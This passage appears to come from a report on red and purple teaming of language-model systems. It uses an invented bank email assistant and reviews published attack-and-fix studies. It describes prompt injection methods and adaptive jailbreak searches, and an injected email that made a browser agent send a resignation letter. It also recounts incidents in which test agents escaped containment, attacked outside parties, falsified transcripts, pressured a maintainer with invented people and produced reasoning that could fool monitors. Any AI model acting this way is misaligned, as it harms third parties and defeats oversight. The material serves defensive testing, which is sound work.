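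The second row shows that the model is still open to injection. It followed injected instructions in 9 of 60 emails, a lower share than 7 of 20, but the emails were different, so the teams can't tell whether the new sentence in the prompt helped. The restriction on lookups matters more. The nine refusals came from a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can read and which give the same answer each time, so they are stronger evidence than nine refusals from a language model would be.

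Because the lookups failed, no balance reached the last step. To test that step, the engineers put an invented balance directly into the assistant's prompt and asked the assistant to send it to an outside address. CISA's testers had similar help at the water organisation.

The exercise leaves other attacks untested. For example, an email could try to make the assistant give later correspondents a false telephone number for the bank, which would require no lookup. The teams add this attack to the list for the next exercise.

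The red team then stores the attack as a regression test, with all five emails, the invented accounts, the number of repetitions and the expected result at each step. A program reruns the test whenever anyone changes the model, the prompt, a filter or a tool, and the bank can block a release that fails. The test should check the alerts as well as the refusals, because a change to the log format could disable a detection rule while the lookup restriction still works. The bank also limits who can read the stored emails, since they work against any assistant with weaker permissions.

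### Monitoring after the exercise

The assistant reads email all year, so attacks can still reach it after an exercise of a few days ends. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing and filters can never make this kind of application immune to attack. All large programs have defects, and language models add ways of failing that they regard as unavoidable in theory. Because the models' outputs vary, engineers also can't give the strong mathematical guarantees that are possible for some ordinary software. Operators should therefore expect some attacks to succeed in normal operation and prepare to notice and respond to them.

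They would like applications built on language models to have an equivalent of endpoint detection and response, in which a security team continuously watches an organisation's computers and follows set procedures when something goes wrong. They say the lack of such an equivalent holds back trustworthy deployment more than any shortage of capable models.

The case for constant monitoring is strong, but it is less clear that monitoring should come first. At the bank, restricting lookups prevented a leak that monitoring would only have reported. Monitoring also helps only if people read the alerts. If a bank switched on every signal for all 14 threats, its staff might well miss the real alerts among the rest, as happened at CISA's government organisation.

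A joint exercise can help analysts choose among the signals. They can keep those triggered by the red team's emails but not by a week of ordinary mail, and adjust or drop the rest. The red team can also get ideas from monitoring. For example, an odd message that an analyst finds in June can become the scenario for July. In its general advice on AI agents, ASD (2026) recommends both regular red teaming and continuous monitoring of what agents do and which tools they use.

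Zhang and colleagues' scheme leaves out attacks on the training stage. It does cover poisoning through live feedback, which is how the gang in the earlier example would attack the fraud classifier, but the bank would need other checks to catch records altered before training.

Organisations also increasingly use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening in new models. The bank's rule about mismatched accounts has the advantage of not depending on the model's reasoning.

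### Matching the test to the layer

The email exercise tests how the assistant behaves but doesn't test most of the software around it. AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source testing tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent, covers more of the system. Its developers, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), explain in *Securing the AI Agent* that they divide an AI agent into four layers and test each with a different method, because establishing a flaw requires different evidence in each layer.

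The lowest layer is infrastructure, such as the servers that run models. The tool identifies the software and its version and compares them with more than 1,400 rules covering over 75 AI components. Fixed rules work well here because a known flaw in a known program leaves a recognisable sign. General-purpose scanners often miss these flaws because many of the programs are too new to be in their databases, and some use version formats the scanners can't compare.

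The next step is to check the tools that an agent can use. Many agents find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and the model relies on each tool's written description. A malicious description can therefore steer the model even if the tool's code is harmless. Fixed rules cannot recognise every misleading description, so AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to review the descriptions and source code. These may also contain instructions aimed at the reviewing model, so AI-Infra-Guard treats everything it inspects as untrusted.

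Weaknesses in an agent's behaviour appear only when someone interacts with it. Here a language model plays the attacker over several turns of conversation, escalating if mild requests fail. Stop rules limit the cost. Canary tokens, which are made-up secrets, let the tool verify a leak when one appears in an answer. The bank could do the same by giving every invented customer a unique balance.

The tool's test of the model itself is meant to measure how often disguised requests get forbidden answers. It applies more than 26 attack methods to requests from 16 datasets, and another model judges the replies.

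At the bank, the first method would check the server that hosts the assistant, and the second would check the code and description of the account lookup. The email exercise is an example of the third. The fourth is mostly the supplier's job, although the bank might run it when choosing between models.

Matching methods to layers seems sensible, and it helps explain why a clean result from one kind of test gives the bank little information about the rest. Yang and colleagues say that rule matching gives almost no false alarms on what its rules cover, but misses any flaw that has no rule. The tool does only the red team's half of the work, producing a list of problems with their severity, evidence and suggested remedies. In a purple exercise, the blue team also has to watch its own logs while the tool runs, and run the tool again after the repairs.

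### Containing the test

When a language model plays the attacker, testers can lose control of the test. This happened twice in July 2026, both times during tests of how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks.

On 8 July, OpenAI started a large set of tests in which tens of thousands of agents each tried to exploit a piece of software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they shared an internal store of software packages, and some found they could use it to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI's software would score their work. The test's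 designers had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible by the permitted route.

The investigators had considerable access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. But there were only three of them, they had six days at OpenAI's offices, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the material. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the general course of events.

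The second case involved AISI, which had asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network. To measure what they could do at their best, it gave them internet access and switched off the models' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

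The activity began on 25 July, and nobody at AISI noticed until the 28th, when general network monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity service. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for watching the test as it ran, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone because this had not seemed necessary before. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains what happened, because other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed.

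In their October report, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's reasoning often described the people it was attacking as simulated, on poor grounds. For instance, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. Reasoning like this can also mislead a monitor that reads it. After a separate incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

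AISI paused its riskiest tests. By 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised its test designs, and was resuming most of the tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes how the company moved training and testing into offline environments and then had its strongest models attack the boundaries, which revealed new routes to the internet.

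A bank whose staff write the test emails by hand runs far less risk than either organisation. If the bank later uses an AI agent as the attacker, the agent should start with no internet connection, and the bank should open only the connections the test requires. Shared services, such as a package store, count as connections too. The engineers should confirm beforehand that the agent can reach its goal by permitted means, and someone with the power to stop the run should watch it.

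The bank should also keep its records where the agent can't change them. METR found that OpenAI's agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsifications of this kind, all small in scale. The bank's assistant is unlikely to do this, but an AI attacker might. The teams should therefore take the lookups in their table from the account database's own log, not from anything the agent wrote.

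## Measuring whether a fix worked

The bank couldn't tell from its retest whether the new sentence in the prompt had helped, because the emails had changed since the first run. A team can misread a before-and-after test in several other ways, many of which make a fix look better than it is.

### What the success rate depends on

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their stated goal. It depends on both the system and how the testers count. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare rates that measure different things.

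The rate depends on the goal. In the bank's retest of 100 emails, it was 9% when the goal was to make the model obey and 0% when the goal was to open another customer's account. A badly chosen goal can make the rate meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found that some were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering them shouldn't count as a failure.

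The rate also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose the true success rate is a, the judge recognises a share t of the real successes, and it mistakes a share f of the failures for successes. On average, the measured rate will be

t × a + f × (1 − a)

If a is 2%, t is 95% and f is 5%, this comes to 6.8%, and most of the recorded successes are mistakes. Even a perfect fix would only lower the measured rate to 5%.

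The bank avoids this problem by counting lookups in the account database's log. Testers who have to decide whether text is harmful often use another language model as the judge, and its errors can differ between systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

### Repeated attempts

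An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one of k = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With p = 0.1%, it is about 10%. Even a low success rate may be too high for an assistant that reads email, because an attacker can easily send another hundred messages.

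Researchers sometimes compare one attack's result after many tries with another's after a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own method of getting forbidden answers and 31% for a rival, but the study gave its own method 392 tries per request and the rival only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set unusually high. They got at least one forbidden answer to 83% of the requests. That is not far below the 88% that an earlier study reported for its best specialised attack, though the earlier study used a different judge.

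The formula works for a single attack with a fixed p. Often a team knows only the average over many attacks, and then the formula overstates the risk. Suppose half of the bank's test emails have a 2% chance of success and the other half never work. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that 63% of the emails will succeed at least once in 100 tries. But 87% of the first half would succeed and none of the second half would, or about 43% overall. The formula's estimate is too high because repeated tries add nothing for emails that have already worked or never will.

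*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real data. For each request, the chance that every try would fail shrank exponentially as the number of tries grew. The average over all requests shrank much more slowly, because a few requests had only a tiny chance of success on each try. The difference can be large. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 17.8% success rate for a single prompt injection attempt when the model was operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, whereas the formula would have predicted almost 100%.

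Estimating p separately for each attack can cause the opposite error if testers record p = 0 for every attack that failed throughout the test, because some of those attacks would have worked with more tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests to predict how many requests would succeed within 1,000 tries. Estimating p separately for each request gave predictions that were too low, with an average error of 12 percentage points. Fitting a smooth distribution of probabilities to the results, which allows for attacks that rarely succeed, reduced the average error to below 2 points. The bank can fit such a distribution only if it stores the result for each email, since a total doesn't show how the successes were spread across emails.

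### When no attack succeeds

If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 20 tries produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. The bound falls to about 3% after 100 tries without a success, and 1% after 300.

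None of the 100 emails in the bank's retest opened another customer's account. From this result alone, the true success rate could still be 3%, and at that rate an attacker who sent another 100 emails would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. The code that refuses the lookups still gives the bank better reason for confidence than the retest does.

The bound also assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. An adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted with the defence in mind, breaks that assumption because the attacker drops the emails that fail and develops the ones that nearly work. Sending the same five emails a million times would shrink the bound to almost nothing but provide very little evidence about whether a different email would succeed.

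Testers can get better evidence by using an attacker that adapts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, learning from each response. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked replies before users saw them, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n rule would put the leak rate below 0.02%, but only for that attacker. A more capable one might find a way to disguise the secrets.

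### Known attacks and fresh variants

Suppose the bank later adds a second filter, a small model that looks for instructions in incoming mail, and its engineers tune it on the five emails stored after the exercise. To measure this filter alone, the red team turns off the older one and counts how often the assistant obeys the instructions in test emails, with and without the new filter. The team uses the five stored emails and ten new ones that the engineers have not seen. The figures are invented.

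| Emails | Obeyed before | Obeyed after |
|---|---|---|
| Known (5 emails, 40 times each) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Fresh (10 emails, 20 times each) | 48 of 200 (24%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| All together | 98 of 400 (24.5%) | 44 of 400 (11%) |

The filter has mostly memorised five emails, so the drop of more than half in the bottom row overstates the improvement. The small drop on fresh emails could be luck, since the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points either way. Even that margin is too narrow, because sending one email 20 times measures the model's randomness, and only ten different emails represent everything an attacker might write. Forty new emails sent five times each would have been a better use of the same 200 messages.

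The combined rate is also easy to improve without improving the filter. If the team sent the known emails 1,800 times and the fresh ones 200 times, the combined rate after the fix would be 3%.

Both scores are useful if the teams keep them separate. The known emails show whether an old fault has come back, and the fresh ones show whether the fix works on anything else. Once the engineers have seen a fresh email, it belongs with the known ones and the red team has to write another. Testing on someone else's test set can be just as revealing. *PIArena* (2026), which compares defences against prompt injection, found that those that worked on one set of tests often failed on others.

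### Defences against adaptive attackers

Fresh emails written in advance are still an easier test than an attacker who can watch the defence and respond. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden answers. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

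The attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against two defences that rely on the wording or layout of the prompt, and from 2% to 96% against a model trained to ignore injected instructions. PIGuard did better than the other filters, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and an automated search attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because a success by anyone counted for all of them. Among individuals who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75%.

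The bank's attackers would have a harder time than the automated search, which could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and, when it faced a filter, could see how confident the filter was. It rarely needed that many attempts. The median for successful attacks was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that settle the assistant's plan before it reads any outside text, because these would have blocked most of their attacks by design. Their results are therefore evidence against defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text, but provide little evidence about defences that limit what the assistant can do.

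Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *AutoDojo*, with a weaker attacker that learned only whether its attacks had worked and had six rounds to revise each one. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4.6% succeeded, so the result depends heavily on the model behind the filter. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions did better, with attacks succeeding at most 11% of the time on every type of task.

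The filters' effectiveness depended heavily on the type of task. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details, and 54% when the user had let the document determine the action. The bank's assistant routinely does the second kind of task, since its job is to read an email and work out what to do about it.

Two other 2026 studies also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) recorded the highest attack success rate against each defence on a small open model. The average of these rates was 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones, though the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases selected for being vulnerable, which may explain some of the gap. AI4I (2026), a research institute in Turin,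 found that fixed jailbreak templates almost never worked on the frontier models it tested, with at most 0.2% confirmed in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that changed in response to refusals. A test that uses only well-known attacks may therefore mostly show that the model's developer already knew about them.

Attackers also improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that defending models were less resistant as the attacking model became more capable, up to Gemini 4 Argon. The bank should record which model it used as the attacker and repeat the test when a much stronger one comes out, even if nothing at the bank has changed.

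### Fixes that break the service

A low attack success rate isn't enough to show that a fix worked, because a filter that deletes all incoming mail would reduce the rate to zero. To detect less obvious losses of function, the teams need to send the assistant ordinary requests before and after the fix and count how many it handles correctly each time. The set should include awkward but legitimate requests, such as one from a customer writing from a new address, or one from a customer who forwards a suspicious email containing a hostile instruction and asks whether it's genuine.

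Ma and colleagues measured how much each defence reduced the number of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. PIGuard and another filter reduced it by between a quarter and a half on every model. One defence that restricts actions cut completed tasks from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5, while another cut them by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, also caused the largest drop on four of the five models. Model developers face the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

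A false fix stops an attack by breaking the service. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) check for this by repeating the attack after each repair and testing whether the service still works. They count the repair as a true success if the attack fails and the service works, and as a disruption if both fail. They tested AI agents repairing ten known flaws in a pharmacy management program. Among agents that simply cooperated, up to 60% of cases were disruptions. There were none when a red agent and a blue agent took turns attacking and repairing. Huang and colleagues think the red agent's detailed reports helped the blue agent make smaller, more precise changes. Ten flaws in one program is a small sample, but the test is easy to copy.

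The same applies to the fraud classifier. A new version that held every payment to a new payee would stop the gang in the earlier example, but it would also hold up many people's rent payments.

### False alarms

Detection rules and filters have another cost, which an exercise tends to hide. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter detects 95% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. In a million emails:

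- 100 are hostile, and the filter flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are ordinary, and the filter flags 9,999 of them.

Fewer than one alert in a hundred points to a hostile email. Reading the alerts at three minutes each would take about 500 hours, and the analysts would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. In an exercise with 100 hostile emails and 100 ordinary ones, the same filter would produce 95 true alerts and one false one, so it would appear to work well.

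Better detection barely helps, because a filter that caught every hostile email would add only five true alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alerts.

A second check can do this. Suppose another filter examines only the flagged emails, confirms 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the ordinary ones. That leaves about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones, or roughly nine hours of reading, but missed attacks rise from 5 to about 14. These figures hold only if the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If the second is a similar model with similar training, it might confirm half of the first one's false alarms, leaving 5,000.

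If narrower permissions let the assistant open only the verified sender's account, analysts can watch for refused lookups instead of suspicious wording. Suppose the model follows the instructions in 15 of the 100 hostile emails, the same share as among those that got past the filter in the retest, and 200 ordinary emails also cause a refusal. Analysts then receive 215 alerts, 15 of them real. That is a lower proportion than with the second check, but an overlooked alert matters much less because the restriction has already stopped all 15 attacks and the model did not follow the other 85. Alerting on refused lookups would still miss attacks that need no lookup, such as the false telephone number.

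### What a joint team should report

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes reporting four things for defences that control an agent's actions: how often attacks succeed, how much usefulness remains, how often the system asks a person for approval, and how much extra work the monitoring adds. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also recommends giving results for each type of task and testing attacks more than once. A purple team has defenders as well as defences, so it should add how quickly they reacted. For the bank, a useful report would contain:

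- the attack success rate before and after the fix, separately for known, fresh and adaptive attacks, with the goal, the judge, the attacker, and the number of different attacks and tries;
- the share of attacks that succeed within a stated number of tries, such as 1, 10 and 100;
- the share of ordinary requests handled correctly before and after, with any added delay or approvals;
- the share of attacks detected, and the number of false alerts to expect per day at the bank's real volume of mail;
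- the time to detect, from the arrival of the first hostile email until an analyst recognises the attack;
- the time to a verified fix, from the first successful attack until the changed system passes a retest with fresh variants and still handles ordinary requests.

The bank should not stop timing detection when the software raises an alert, because staff may not act on it, as happened at the government organisation CISA described. It should also state whether the detection time comes from an open exercise or a covert test.

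The bank should list unfinished repairs alongside its average time to a verified fix. If it finds four weaknesses, fixes three of them in 2, 5 and 11 days, and still has the fourth open after 90, the average for completed fixes is six days, which excludes the fourth weakness.

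## Published attack-and-fix cycles and their results

Several AI developers have published accounts of attacking a system, fixing what they found and attacking it again. None of the accounts below reports how long defenders took to notice an attack. Defenders usually didn't need to notice one, because the attackers gave their findings to the developers, who retrained the model. The accounts are therefore better evidence about whether fixes work than about purple teaming as a whole.

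### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used to teach its Phi-3 language models, released in April 2024, to refuse harmful requests. A training team fine-tuned a model on examples of safe answers and used automated tests to choose the best versions. Microsoft's AI red team, which worked independently of the trainers, then tried to get harmful content out of those versions. The trainers added examples to address what the red team had found. The two teams repeated the cycle several times, but Microsoft doesn't say how many.

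The red team imitated two kinds of user. One asked directly for harmful content, either in a single message or in a longer conversation where GPT-4 played the user. The other disguised its requests with simple codes, used well-known jailbreaks, or began with innocent questions and gradually escalated. After several rounds of attacks and fixes, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average.

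That figure was measured on prompts the red team had used, and the trainers had built some of their examples from the red team's reports. It is therefore more like the bank's result on its five stored emails than a result on new emails. Microsoft also says repeated rounds addressed many more risks than a single round of training usually does, but it gives no figures for a model that received the same amount of safety training all at once. The improvement may have come from the extra examples rather than the cycle.

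The finished models were also rather cautious. On a public test with 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, Phi-3-mini refused 75% of the harmful prompts and 23% of the harmless ones. A Llama 3 model refused about 82% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. Microsoft monitored the quality of the models' answers during training but doesn't give refusal rates from before the cycle, so it's unclear how much of the caution came from the fixes. Some attacks still worked. A later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, produced harmful content during extended role-play in all four languages the red team tried.

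The Phi-3 break-fix cycle meets the conditions for purple teaming, except that the trainers did not watch the attacks arrive at a running service or look for them in its logs. A company that put Phi-3 into a product would therefore not have learned from the exercise whether its own staff would notice an attack.

### A red team for a hundred products

The same red team had tested more than 100 of Microsoft's AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the red team only finds risks, while each product's own team develops the fixes. The paper gives no overall figures for how many fixes worked.

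Only one of the five case studies by Bullwinkel and colleagues includes a repair. A video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and a specially made file could make the service send requests to Microsoft's internal systems. The product team updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. The paper doesn't mention attacking the service again after the repair, but this was an ordinary software flaw with a known patch, so the repair is easier to trust than most. In one of the other four case studies, a model that usually refused to help with illegal activities often complied when the red team wrote the request on an image.

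Another operation shows why the people making a fix need to see the whole attack. The red team used prompts in less common languages to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the product write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A product team that heard only about the last step might block that script and leave the first two weaknesses in place.

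Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that purple teaming may do more than a single round of red teaming to make attacks difficult, partly because a fix can create new risks. This is plausible, but they haven't compared the two.

### Testers from outside the company

Government institutes also test companies' models. According to teiss, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given CAISI access to released and unreleased models, along with detailed documentation, so that its researchers could look for weaknesses. Testers who know how a defence works can spend their time attacking it instead of guessing what it is. OpenAI has worked with CAISI on testing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for defensive security work. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* sets out plans to develop shared datasets and test methods with CAISI, and to study high-risk capabilities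 with AISI. Such arrangements can become purple teaming if the company changes something in response and the institute attacks it again.

Microsoft has since sought help from universities as well. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. The company has given money to 18 university labs on six continents, and it is recruiting specialists to join its red team when a test needs particular expertise, such as knowledge of a language. The gifts are modest; the University of Washington received $25,000, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026).

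The gifts have no conditions, which protects the researchers' independence but also means the labs don't have to attack Microsoft's products or check its repairs. The alliance gives Microsoft more people who can find problems, but the product teams still have to fix them.

### Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed results, including an unflattering one. The attack it covers is much like the one on the bank's assistant. A user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has planted instructions. The conversation also contains private information, such as the user's passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that sends that information to the attacker.

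Three programs searched for attack instructions that would succeed. TAP and Actor Critic wrote theirs in ordinary language, while Beam Search added strings of random text. Each program tested its attempts on one set of invented conversations, and the researchers then scored the best attempt on another set. In every scenario, at least one program succeeded in more than 70% of conversations against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0. Creating a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

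The researchers then generated thousands of successful attacks and trained Gemini 2.5 on them, pairing each with a safe response that did what the user had asked and ignored the planted instruction. The training included the email function but not the calendar function, so they could test whether it also helped the model resist attacks involving the calendar.

| Attack | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
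|---|---|---|
| Old attacks, developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| New search, email: TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| New search, email: Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| New search, email: Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| New search, calendar: TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| New search, calendar: Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| New search, calendar: Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The fix worked much better against the old attacks than against new ones. When the attack programs could search again with Gemini 2.5 as the target, their average success rate over the six combinations fell only from 89% to 42%. TAP did almost as well on the calendar as before. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had tested only the old attacks.

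The figures don't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways and the researchers had no version of Gemini 2.5 without the training to compare it with. They think its greater ability probably made it easier to attack, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. If so, the training helped more than the difference in the table. But the same three programs produced the training examples and carried out the final test, so an attacker using another method might succeed more often.

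The researchers also report that the trained model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. This is some evidence that the training did no general damage, but it doesn't show whether the model now ignores legitimate requests in people's email.

The researchers also tested a much simpler defence, adding a warning after the retrieved text that told the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, this cut TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8% without any retraining. With the warning added to the trained Gemini 2.5, the rate fell to 6.2%.

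That result needs some caution because prompt-based defences did so badly in Nasr and colleagues' tests. The warning fits this test perfectly, since every attack in the test involves revealing private information. Shi and colleagues expect it to work less well against more complicated attacks, and it could also stop users from sharing their own details when they want to. The search for attacks may also have been too weak. In 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, attacks developed against the defended model did worse than attacks developed against the undefended one, so the search sometimes missed attacks that worked.

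The Gemini project falls short of full purple teaming for the same reason as the Phi-3 project. The researchers tested the model on its own, without the public product's additional protections and with no one monitoring it.

### Atlas

OpenAI applied a similar method to Atlas, a web browser already in use, whose agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a language model to attack the agent. The attacker drafts an instruction to plant in content the agent will read, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker can revise the instruction several times before finalizing it. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

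In one example, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

The company trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around the model. It also uses records of successful attacks to look for ways to improve monitoring, and it plans to imitate attacks it sees in real use. This brings Atlas closer to purple teaming than Phi-3 or Gemini, because the findings can reach the people who monitor the live product.

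It is unclear how well the update worked, because OpenAI doesn't report a success rate from before or after it, the number of rounds, or any measure of whether the agent became less useful. OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access, which would limit the damage from any attack the new training fails to stop.

### Red and blue agents taking turns

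RvB, the method behind the pharmacy software experiment, automates both attack and defense. In each round, a red agent attacks the program and writes a report explaining how to repeat the attack. A blue agent reads the report and the source code, writes a patch, restarts the service and checks it. The red agent then attacks the patched program. Both agents start afresh each round, and only the changes to the program carry over.

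Huang and colleagues ran this for five rounds on the ten known flaws. The blue agent started behind the comparison group of cooperating agents, overtook it in the third round with 80% of the flaws fixed, and reached 90% in the fifth. The red agent also improved, from five working exploits to seven. By the end, RvB had used over 18% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) than the comparison group, so its advantage did not come from using more tokens.

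The comparison group makes this the strongest of the published experiments, but the group's name is a little misleading because it could suggest that cooperation, which purple teaming also involves, led to the broken services. According to Huang and colleagues, the cooperating agents lacked an immediate new attack to check each repair. A purple team that retests its fixes would have that check.

Another test applied the method to a filter that blocks attempts to get harmful answers from a model. The red agent rewrote its requests until one got through, and the blue agent added rules to the filter. Over four rounds, the share of attacks blocked rose from 0% to 45%, and the average length of a successful attack rose from 1.5 turns to 11. The filter rarely blocked harmless requests. It also became better at stopping attacks from earlier rounds, so the new rules had not undone the old ones.

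However, more than half of the attacks still got through in the final round. Huang and colleagues argue that the filter had learned general principles, because it also improved on four outside sets of harmful prompts. On one of these, the share it blocked rose only from 96% to 99%, but the original filter had left little room for improvement. The 45% figure is more informative because the attacker could adapt.

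*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reports further RvB experiments with different models and recommends the method for repairing software. The two papers share several authors, so the second is not an independent check of the first.

Companies are starting to sell similar systems. Channel Insider's *Microsoft Unveils Project Perception and New AI Cyber Model for Enterprise Security* describes a platform with red agents that attack, blue agents that investigate the findings and judge how serious they are, and green agents that recommend or make repairs. Separating these jobs could help if the agent that judges a repair did not write it.

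### How much the cases prove

| Case | Who attacked | Who made the fix | Rounds | Attack after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | Red team with automated tools | Training team | Several | Yes, with results on the red team's own prompts |
| Video service | Red team | Product team | One | None reported |
| Gemini | Search programs | Same research team | One reported | Yes, with old and new attacks |
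| Atlas | Trained language model | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes, during training, without published results |
| RvB, software | AI agent | AI agent | Five | Yes |
| RvB, filter | AI agent | AI agent | Four | Yes |

On a strict reading, none of these is purple teaming, because none of the accounts describes a blue team comparing the attacks with a live system's records as the attacks happened. RvB follows the right sequence of steps, but its blue agent receives a report, so it never has to detect an attack. The others are mostly cycles of testing and retraining, and one is an ordinary software repair.

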